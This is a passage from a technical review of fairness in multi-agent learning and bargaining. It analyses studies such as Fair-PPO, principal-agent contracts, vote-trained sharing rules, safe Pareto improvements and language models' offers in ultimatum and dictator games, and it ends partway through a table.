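- *Counterfactual fairness*: a car's expected payoff would stay the same if its type of driver changed.
- *Conditional statistical parity*: expected payoffs are equal among cars that are alike in some legitimate respect, such as top speed.

The same team built these definitions into training in La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective. For demographic parity, the penalty is proportional to

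p · |gap in past rewards| + f · |gap in predicted rewards|

where each gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, and p and f are weights. Demographic parity itself compares expected payoffs, so a coin toss that gives 10 to one group or the other satisfies it. The first part of the penalty uses the rewards from the last episode, so it charges for a gap of 10 every time.

This penalty's effect on behaviour is not obvious. Once an episode is over, the gap in past rewards is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from an objective doesn't change which policy maximises it. The formula doesn't show how the algorithm traces the gap back to particular actions.

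La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital. One agent sends patients to wards, another assigns nurses and robots to escort them, and a third moves doctors to where they are needed. The two groups are patients with and without a mobility impairment. The researchers also tested two earlier methods: FEN, in which an agent switches between an efficient policy and fairer ones, and SOTO, which combines a selfish policy with one trained on a welfare function. The last column is the gap divided by the number of patients treated, times 100.

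| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap | Gap per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.4 |
| Fair-PPO (p = 0.25, f = 0.25) | 105.7 | 6.98 | 6.6 |
| Fair-PPO (p = 0.25, f = 0.5) | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.3 |
| Fair-PPO (p = 0.5, f = 0.25) | 68.7 | 5.31 | 7.7 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 5.3 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 3.8 |

The third Fair-PPO setting reduced the gap by 22% and the number of patients treated by 35%. A hospital that treats fewer patients has fewer rewards to distribute unequally, so the smaller gap looks partly like levelling down. The gap grew relative to the number of patients treated, and SOTO had the smallest gap by that measure.

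Even the 35% reduction may not be due to fairness. In a separate set of results on conditional statistical parity, plain PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day, even though it has no fairness penalty. The number of patients treated therefore seems to vary a lot between training runs.

La Malfa and colleagues also used a berry-harvesting game in which half the agents could move only every second turn. Fair-PPO agents with a small gap between the groups spent more time ripening bushes, which helps others, while those with a large gap spent more time eating. Fair-PPO and SOTO performed about equally well.

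### Contracts for agents of different ability

A fairness penalty can also apply to a single agent that sets the terms for the rest. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) train a *principal*, an agent that pays others to work. At each step it offers all of them the same share of whatever they produce. They can refuse the offer, and working has a cost. Each agent has a hidden *type*, a number that multiplies what it produces.

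The principal maximises its own profit minus λ times the variance of everyone's accumulated wealth, including its own. Tłuczek and colleagues point out that a penalty on the agents' variance alone would be zero if the agents earned nothing and the principal kept everything. The profit term is also necessary, because a principal that minimised only variance could offer terms so bad that everyone refused, leaving all parties equal at zero.

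Suppose two agents produce 6 and 3, with no costs or earlier wealth. If the principal offers a share s, the agents get 6s and 3s and the principal keeps 9(1 − s). The variance is smallest at s = 0.64, which gives the agents 3.9 and 1.9 and the principal 3.2. With λ = 1, the principal's interest in profit lowers the best share to 0.54. One agent always gets twice as much as the other, so no single share can make them equal. The principal can only make their incomes more equal over time, for example by offering more when the weaker agent is likely to produce something.

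Tłuczek and colleagues tested this with two agents in a coin game. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to that agent, and any other coin is worth 0.2. These values are then multiplied by type. Wealth here includes the principal's wealth.

| Principal | Total wealth | Gini index | Wealth of the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own profit | 3.4 | 0.80 | −0.2 |
| Always offers two thirds | 45.5 | 0.05 | 11.2 |
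| Profit plus 12 times the agents' output | 43.0 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Profit minus the variance (λ = 1) | 45.5 | 0.01 | 14.7 |

The purely selfish principal lost most of its own income by offering the agents too little. The variance penalty made the parties almost equal without reducing total wealth, although the simple rule of offering two thirds did almost as well.

The second test was a more complex game in which agents gather materials, trade them and build houses. With λ = 0.1, total wealth was 306, compared with 181 for the fixed offer, but it varied widely between training runs. With λ = 1, it was 152. The stronger penalty cut the variance from 2,162 to 516 but lowered the Gini index only slightly, from 0.087 to 0.078. Doubling everyone's wealth quadruples the variance but doesn't change the Gini index, so a variance penalty can discourage a group from getting richer even if its members'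 shares stay the same. Both games had only two agents, and Tłuczek and colleagues acknowledge that the learned contracts are hard to analyse.

### A language model that grades each episode

*FairMarket-RL* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of a formula to score fairness. In its simulated electricity market, two sellers post prices and quantities, and one buyer chooses how much to buy from each. After each episode, the language model reads a summary of the trades and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for fairness to the buyer and one for fairness between the sellers.

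A seller's training reward is its profit, minus penalties for unsold stock and unmet demand, plus a bonus for each fairness score. The buyer's reward is the bonus for fairness to the buyer, minus its spending and the penalty for unmet demand. The bonuses start at zero and grow during training so that the agents learn to trade first. Each seller receives the bonus for fairness between sellers in proportion to its share of sales. With a score of 0.8, a seller with 60% of the sales gets 0.48 of the full bonus and its rival gets 0.32, so this bonus also rewards a seller for taking sales from its rival.

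| Measure | Without the grader | With the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness scores | 0.35–0.40 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Demand met | about 70% | 92% |
| Sellers' profits | second seller about 35% ahead | margins of 24–26% |

The rise in the fairness scores is weak evidence because the agents were trained to score well with the same grader. The profits and the demand met are better evidence because they are measured without the grader, but the demand figure doesn't fit the market as described. Jadhav and colleagues report that the buyer's demand was fully met in 92.1% of episodes. One seller stocks 8 to 25 units, the other stocks 10 to 30, and the buyer's demand is 20 to 50. If all three numbers are uniform and independent, the sellers together have enough stock in only about 56% of episodes.

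The timing is also unclear. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the convergence of the sellers' rewards at around episode 4,500 to the bonus for fairness between sellers reaching full strength, but their schedule starts that bonus only at episode 6,000 of 20,000. They also did not compare the grader with a simple penalty on the difference in profits, so the experiment can't show that a language model is needed.

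### A rule trained to win votes

All these methods require someone to decide in advance what counts as fair, or to choose a judge. A designer could instead let the people affected vote. Relying on simulated people can lead to odd policies. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the AI Economist, a system that taxed simulated workers so as to maximise total income multiplied by equality. It set rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes, which real voters would be unlikely to accept.

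In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a money-sharing rule to win votes. In their game, one player received 10 coins per round and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. The competing rules included the three fairness ideals from the Norwegian experiment described earlier.

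Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three others have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. A strict egalitarian rule gives each player 4.4. A libertarian rule returns 8 to the rich player and 3.2 to each of the others. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so the rich player gets 2.5 and each of the others gets 5.0. Under this last rule, the rich player loses half its contribution and has good reason to stop contributing.

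Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, and used the new data to improve the simulation. In the final tests, groups played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted on which rule to use for a paid bonus game.

| Rival to the trained rule | Votes for the trained rule |
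|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| People paid to divide the fund and win votes | 62.4% |

The winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. When the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each, it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, so neither was reliably more popular. The rule trained on rational players favoured the three poorer players so strongly that the rich one soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

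The most obvious objection is that a majority can vote to exploit a minority. Koster and colleagues accept this as a general risk but consider it less serious in their game, where the disadvantaged are the majority. In a game where the disadvantaged are a minority, a designer who wanted to protect them would have to add a safeguard, which means choosing a principle of fairness after all.

Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, note that the designer must also choose the voters and the voting rule. The voters were online workers in the UK and the US, and they did not discuss the rules with each other. People who know that their behaviour will shape a rule might act strategically to influence it. A later version of the method starts from a random rule and improves it through about seven rounds of human votes, so researchers no longer have to supply rival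 rules, but they still have to choose the voters.

It is also unclear whether the votes measure fairness. In pilot tests, Koster and colleagues found that the best predictor of a player's vote was their own payout divided by the coins they had received, and they based the simulated voters on this finding. An extra coin of payout raises that ratio by 0.5 for a player who received 2 coins and by 0.1 for a player who received 10. The training therefore found a rule that many players profited from, which may differ from the one an impartial observer would call fair.

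### Comparing the cost of fairness

The effect of fairness on the total ranges from a large gain to a large loss:

| Study | Change in method | Total or efficiency | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Cleanup | from sum to product | 40 → 120 apples | Gini of apples: about 0.8 → 0.2 or less |
| Tłuczek and colleagues, coins | from fixed offer to variance penalty | 45.5 → 45.5 wealth | Gini of wealth: 0.05 → 0.01 |
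| La Malfa and colleagues, hospital | from PPO to Fair-PPO with the smallest gap | 105.9 → 68.7 patients | gap between groups: 6.83 → 5.31 |
| Jadhav and colleagues, market | from no grader to grader | 70% → 92% of demand met | grader's scores: 0.35–0.40 → 0.87–0.88 |

Much of this variation comes from the choice of baseline. The large gain in Cleanup is relative to agents that had barely learned to harvest, and the coin game would show a very large gain if the baseline were the selfish principal. Fairness tends to appear harmless or even beneficial to the group's results when the baseline is a group that has failed to cooperate. It is more likely to worsen them when the group already works well and depends on specialised roles, as with the slow pursuers.

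The fairness results can't be ranked, because the indices measure different things. If one group's members get 10 and 0 and the other's get 5 and 5, the gap between the group averages is zero, but the Gini index is 0.375. In La Malfa and colleagues' berry game, FEN had the smallest gap between groups but by far the worst Gini index, along with low rewards, because its agents ate the berries until they ran out. A grader's score of 0.87 also doesn't correspond to any particular Gini index.

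Even two Gini indices may not be comparable. Xu and colleagues calculate theirs from the apples eaten by seven agents, while Tłuczek and colleagues use the wealth of two agents and the principal that pays them. For the coin toss, an index calculated from average payoffs would also show perfect equality, while one calculated separately for each episode would show the highest possible inequality. If researchers published every agent's payoff in every episode, others could calculate the same index for each method and compare the results.

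## What happens when agents with different ideas of fairness meet

In most of these simulations, one designer trained all the agents together under a single idea of fairness. McKee and colleagues noted in 2020 that most research on games with mixed incentives trained agents this way, through self-play or in fixed groups. Agents that work for different companies may first meet when they have real business to settle, each with a reasonable but different rule for sharing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

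### Symmetric and asymmetric bargaining problems

Some bargaining problems have an obvious fair answer. Stastny and colleagues compare a symmetric game to their game described earlier, which has payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2). In both games, the players get nothing unless they choose the same option, B or S.

| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

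A game is symmetric if, for any payoffs (a, b) that the players can reach, they can also reach (b, a). In the symmetric game, they can toss a coin that both can see, which gives each player 2.5 on average. No other option gives a larger total, minimum or product, so agents with different welfare functions can all accept the coin toss.

In the asymmetric game, B gives the highest sum of the players' average payoffs, S gives the highest minimum, and a coin toss between B and S gives the highest product, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

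Welfare functions can still rule out some outcomes. Suppose the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but the second has a lower total, a larger gap and a much poorer worst-off player. An impartial welfare function, one that ignores which player gets which payoff, must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1). Since (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, no impartial function prefers (1, 11). The same argument can't be used to choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

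This test works only if the two players' payoffs are on a common scale. Dividing the first player's payoffs by 15 changes the outcomes to (1, 10) and (0.07, 11), and the second outcome now has the larger total.

### Separately trained agents with different rules

Stastny and colleagues ran experiments with two asymmetric games. One repeats the asymmetric game above many times. In the other, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. The agent whose colour matches the disagreement coin collects it alone. Their combined reward is largest if they always take the cooperation coin, but one of them then earns more than the other. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the poorer agent sometimes take a disagreement coin.

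The researchers used two learning algorithms. One, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and punishes a partner that departs from that policy. Some of these agents maximised the sum of returns. Others maximised that sum minus a penalty for gaps between the agents' running totals of reward, which were similar to those Hughes and colleagues used. The other algorithm, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function but accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns.

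Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents under whichever welfare function gave it the highest score, so a low score means the pair did badly under every welfare function they used. In the prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, cooperation between separately trained agents fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

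In the repeated game, agents that follow different fairness rules choose different options and get nothing in every round. This happens even when neither agent is greedy, for example when the first player's agent insists on equality and the second player's agent insists on the larger total, so that each follows the rule that favours the other player. In the coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different rule for cheating and punished it.

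LOLA agents, trained without a welfare function, had the same problem. In the repeated game, different pairs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate when they played each other. The evidence from the coin game is weaker. Nearly all the LOLA agents there learned a roughly equal division, so the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the largest total payoff "utilitarian". They saw little extra failure when these agents played the others.

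Fairness objectives may still be better than aggressive ones. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models bargained on behalf of vehicles and reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Settings with fairness-oriented objectives generally led to more agreements than settings where both agents were aggressive.

### Agents that can switch rules

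Stastny and colleagues propose *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, the agent starts with one welfare function from a set it finds acceptable. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from the set. If the partner seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it. The agent checks for a different rule before punishing, so an honest disagreement does not lead to punishment.

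Suppose both agents accept both rules, and each picks one at random every round until they match. They have a one-in-two chance of matching each round, so they waste one round on average. A flexible agent can also match a partner that accepts only one rule, as long as the flexible agent accepts that rule too. If the agents have no rule in common, they never match. In the repeated game, coordination failed only in this case.

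Flexibility has a price, because a partner with only one rule will always get its way. Suppose one company wants its agent to get 4 from the larger total, and another wants its agent to get 2 from the equal split. Ignoring the rounds that the agents waste before they match, the companies can expect these payoffs:

| | Second agent accepts both rules | Second agent insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
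| First agent accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on the larger total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does best with an agent that insists if the other company's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's insists. The companies therefore face a new bargaining problem over how flexible to make their agents.

An appendix by Stastny and colleagues suggests that better engineering can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose that the payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2) both come from equilibria, and each agent insists on the one it prefers. The first agent can get at most 2 against a partner that insists on (2, 2), because otherwise (2, 2) would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can get at most 1. An agent that does better against partners with other rules is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so others can exploit it.

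These experiments assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. Even after training, a tit-for-tat agent needs this information to work out what is optimal under each welfare function, so that it can tell a disagreement about fairness from cheating. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic, partly because agents may have reasons to misreport their preferences.

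### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also keep its own idea of fairness and still make deals with agents that disagree. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. They can read each other's code, so each knows which deals the other will accept.

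Suppose Ann's agent is playing Ben's, which will cooperate in only three of the four rounds. If Ann's agent cooperates in all four, it gets 9 and Ben's gets 14. This is better for Ann than 8, but if her agent accepts such deals, every agent that reads its code will offer them instead of a deal that gives each agent 12.

Refusing everything below 12 would also lose worthwhile deals, because Ben's agent may sincerely believe that 11 for Ann and 13 for Ben is fair. (These numbers are only illustrative, since Ben can get at most 12.7 in this game if Ann gets 11.) Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would from the fair deal. A deal of 10 for Ann and 11 for Ben passes this test for both agents, because Ben gets less than the 12 that Ann's agent considers fair and Ann gets less than the 11 that Ben's agent considers fair. Neither side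 gains from its own view of fairness, but both get more than 8.

An agent can prepare a series of such deals, each slightly worse for both sides than the last. Yudkowsky's example starts at (100, 100) and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). Suppose Ann's agent uses this series and Ben's uses (90, 110), (89, 108), (88, 106) and so on. The two series meet at (80, 90). If Ben's agent had been greedier and started from (80, 120), with steps of the same size, they would have met at (60, 80), and Ben would have received 80 instead of 90.

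A commenter on the post, Stuart, proposed giving each agent what the other considers fair for it. In this example, Ann gets 90 and Ben gets 100, which is better for both than (80, 90). Neither agent can gain by changing its view of fairness, because its view affects only the other's payoff. Another commenter objected that an agent could then lower the other's payoff out of spite, or threaten to, without lowering its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent's own payoff would fall too. Designers can choose a compromise between the two proposals, since smaller penalties waste less when the disagreement is honest but are a weaker deterrent.

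A third commenter suggested accepting unfair offers at random. If Ann's agent accepts the (11, 13) deal 80% of the time, Ben's agent can expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, and Ann's agent can expect 10.4. Ben's agent would do no worse with the deal Ann's agent considers fair, so it has no reason to ask for more.

In general, let k be what the proposer would keep, f what it would get from a fair deal and d what it would get without a deal. The responder should accept with a probability just below

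(f − d)/(k − d).

If a fair deal gives each agent 10, no deal gives them nothing and the proposer wants to keep 15, the responder accepts with a probability just under 2/3. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 10. If the proposer asks for only 11, the responder accepts about 91% of the time, so a small honest disagreement about fairness rarely prevents a deal. The students in the ultimatum game have a similar effect as a group. They reject about half of all 20% offers, so a proposer who makes such an offer earns only about 40% of the money on average.

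As with other threats to reject an offer, the responder needs a way to commit in advance, such as code that the proposer can read.

The formula doesn't require comparing the two sides' utilities, because rescaling the proposer's utilities leaves the fraction unchanged. But the responder needs to know the proposer's fallback. Suppose the proposer who wants to keep 15 secretly has an alternative worth 6. If the responder accepts with probability 2/3, the proposer can expect 2/3 × 15 + 1/3 × 6 = 12, and so gains by making the unfair offer. To prevent this, the responder would have to accept less than 4/9 of the time. Yudkowsky similarly warns that a smaller deal doesn't deter the other side if they can get the same deal again from someone else.

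The proposal also doesn't say which deal is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition and asks only how an agent should act on it.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this idea. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, it must have a response that keeps the outcome in this set, and a continuity condition rules out sudden jumps in these responses. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the agents' sets overlap. The agents choose an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for all of them.

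In one example, full cooperation gives two agents 1 each, but each agent thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If an agent gets less than 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to fall below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. Each then gets x, where x = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − x), or about 0.77. Two slightly greedy agents thus lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would give them. The theorem guarantees that the agents reach an agreement, but the agreement can be bad for both. An agent that accepts only outcomes in which it defects also meets the theorem's conditions, and two such agents would get nothing.

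### Gains without an agreed split

Yudkowsky's rule wastes some value so that agents don't gain by making unfair demands. *Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to reduce the losses from disagreement without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on them in April 2026. The agenda defines them as changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two sides could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

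*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that dispute part of a sea passage. Each asserts its claim by sending its navy or making an announcement. If both expect to win the disputed part, which is worth 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy them, because no outcome has a total value above 7. But they can each write "navy" or "announcement" on paper, reveal their choices, and carry out a result they arranged beforehand.

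| Choices | Payoffs in the real dispute | Payoffs under the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The countries can produce these payoffs with lotteries. For instance, they could let one country control the whole passage, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. A two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8) gives (5, 2) on average. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can get from an equal chance of war and joint control.)

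Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, which is at least as good for any v up to 5. Since this only rescales the payoffs, each country still has the same reasons to choose one word or the other. Both can therefore accept the arrangement without agreeing on who would have won. But they have to know the payoffs. If winning the disputed part were really worth 6 to one country, the lottery would still give it only 5, leaving it worse off.

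*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method with payments, including payments to outsiders. Suppose two players get 3 each if both give way, 5 and 1 if only one does, and −9 each if neither does. They choose on paper, as before. If neither gives way on paper, then instead of actually colliding they take an outcome worth 6 in total and pay an outsider 24, so each still ends up with −9.

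The players sell the right to this payment in advance. In the equilibrium where each refuses to give way one time in six, the payment is due one time in 36. An outsider might therefore pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the right, and the players share this money whatever happens. The outsider must not be able to influence their choices, and the players must not learn the price until they have chosen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly suggested giving a third agent the value that two disagreeing agents would otherwise waste.

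Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. In these games, allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and much larger. It also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to choose, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their respective sides. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite slot, no meeting happens and both sides get 0.

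A program that can renegotiate first works out what the original demands would lead to. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of improvements it would accept, and they choose from the improvements in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to refuse improvements that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In this example that payoff is 1 for each assistant, so the two sides would at least meet in the third slot. Each assistant could also have got 1 by giving in completely, so this fallback does not reward stubbornness.

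In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), the first agent would be guaranteed 2 and the second 1, which is also the most they can get if each insists on its preferred equilibrium. The agents could reach this result through a lottery with equal chances of (4, 1), (2, 2) and nothing.

The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, commit at the same time, and don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an agent may demand more if it knows that failed talks will do little harm, which gives others a reason to reject the arrangement. It also says the published algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the fallback even to partners that bargain harder as a result. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical, and it is not yet known whether trained agents would make the same choices on paper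 as in the real game.

### Whether inequity aversion survives competition

Most of these methods require agents to know a lot about each other. Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, shows that a simple dislike of inequality can benefit even agents that know very little. In the paper's model, two agents divide 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Selfish agents value an outcome by their own share alone. Fair-minded agents value it as their own share minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whether they are ahead or behind.

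Each pair plays 50 rounds. The agents start with random expectations, count how often their partner makes each demand, and choose whatever would do best against those frequencies. They don't know their partner's type or preferences. The table shows the average number of units an agent collects, with nothing subtracted for any dislike of inequality. The most both could collect is 250 each.

| Agent | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
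|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded agents collect more than selfish agents against either type of partner. One reason is that they are slower to settle for a small share. If an agent expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5, a selfish agent demands only 2.5 once it thinks the chance of 7.5 is above 50%. A fair-minded agent does so only above 71%, because it dislikes getting less than its partner. When a fair-minded agent met a selfish one, 90% of runs ended in an even split, 7% favoured the fair-minded agent and 2% favoured the selfish agent. Two fair-minded agents also waste less because they agree faster, after about 3 rounds on average, compared with 6 for two selfish agents.

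If agents that collect more have more offspring, and offspring inherit their parents' preferences, the fair-minded type takes over. Torsell proves this for very large populations and simulates 1,000 populations of 200 agents. The fair-minded type took over in 990 of them, and the selfish type won only in populations that started with very few fair-minded agents.

This result depends on learning within a lifetime. All three kinds of pair have the same equilibria, so comparing equilibria would not reveal the advantage. In an earlier model that Torsell cites, inequity aversion spread when players knew each other's type, but this did not hold under uncertainty. Torsell's agents don't need to know their partner's type, but the fair-minded ones do need to see how many units their partner gets.

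The advantage almost disappears when the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6. Torsell also cautions that the result covers only two types of agent and one game. An agent that always demanded 7.5 would eventually push these fair-minded agents down to 2.5, because even after the penalty they value that outcome at 1.25, which is better than nothing. Since all the fair-minded agents agree that an even split is fair, the model doesn't test what happens when ideas of fairness differ.

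It is also unknown whether human norms of fairness would persist when people bargain with AI agents. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people who traded coloured chips tended to offer one chip for each chip they requested. Bayesian agents, which update probability estimates as they bargain, had many offers rejected but still gained the most.

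## How language models divide money in bargaining experiments

A language model's habits in sharing money come from the text it learned from and from further training on people's ratings of its answers. Developers don't usually give it a formula. Researchers test these habits by describing a game in words, asking the model for a decision and repeating the question many times. The model receives no money, so its payoff is only a number in the prompt.

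### Selfish, even and very generous offers

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. The prompts stated the rules and asked how much to propose and why. Separate prompts asked for the lowest share the model would accept. Araujo and Uhlig report 50 repetitions of each combination, but their sample sizes imply about 100 for most models.

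The last two columns show changes in the offer, in percentage points.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept | When stakes rise tenfold | When the responder is a person, not an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0 | +7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% | +6 | −24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% | −5 | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% | −9 | about 0 |
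| Mistral (7B) | 62% | 47% | −5 | +7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% | −13 | +13 |

GPT-5 mini came close to the selfish solution, while Mistral and Llama 3.2 gave away well over half. Llama 3.3 gave away almost everything when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person. Its average of 44% was therefore close to the human average, even though it rarely chose a split near 44%.

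Most models offered people more than they offered other AIs, but Gemma 3 offered AIs more. Most models answered the same prompt similarly each time, so their offers are fairly predictable from the stakes and the players.

### Whether fear of rejection explains the generosity

The models' explanations mostly describe rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would accept the offer. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect this risk.

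Avoiding rejection can explain why a model offers half, but it is a poor reason to offer more. Keeping $1 for certain is better than proposing an even split only if the responder would reject the even split more than 80% of the time. As responders, none of the six models demanded more than 47% on average. So either the models badly misjudged the risk, or their explanations don't describe how they arrived at their offers. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated reason doesn't show that a model optimised anything.

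Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers lost, assuming that people accept any offer of at least 25% and that each model accepts its own average minimum. Llama 3.3 lost about 96% of what it could have earned when it played for itself against another AI, because it gave so much away. GPT-5 mini lost about 92% when it advised a person facing another person, because it recommended offering only about 3.5%, which the other person would reject under this assumption. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training for politeness may cost models money, but this can't explain GPT-5 mini's losses.

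The dictator game is a better test of whether a model's offers depend on the risk of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave both games to ten models. They adapted the instructions from an experiment in Northeast India, which used stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. They told each model that it had either no prior wealth or 493 rupees, and asked each question 150 times.

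GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1 generally offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the highest stake, giving 16% as a dictator and offering 10% in the ultimatum game. The other five models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more as dictators.

Neither selfishness nor inequity aversion can explain giving less when the other player can reject the offer, because the risk of rejection is only a reason to offer more. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models did not understand the strategic difference between the games. The wording may also have contributed, since the dictator prompt called the other player a "receiver" instead of a "responder", which might suggest a gift.

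DeepSeek-R1 gives the clearest evidence of strategic offers. In the dictator game, it almost always gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, but it often offered more. In its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being rejected.

Few of the ten models were good substitutes for human proposers. Four consistently offered more than the people in the Indian experiment, two offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. Most models also offered less when told they had prior wealth, which had little effect on people. Adding a sentence that asked for human-like decisions made seven models more generous, which usually made them less realistic because most already offered more than people did.

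### Estimating α and β

Several researchers have tried to summarise such choices with the Fehr–Schmidt weights, α for being behind and β for being ahead. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a dictator game in which the proposer keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses a share. They collected about 120 answers from each model and varied the size of the pot, whether they asked for a reason, and the model's role. The model either advised "Player A", played Player A in a third-person description, or played directly in the first person.

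The table shows approximate gifts when the prompt did not ask for a reason.

| Model | Adviser | Playing "Player A" | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |

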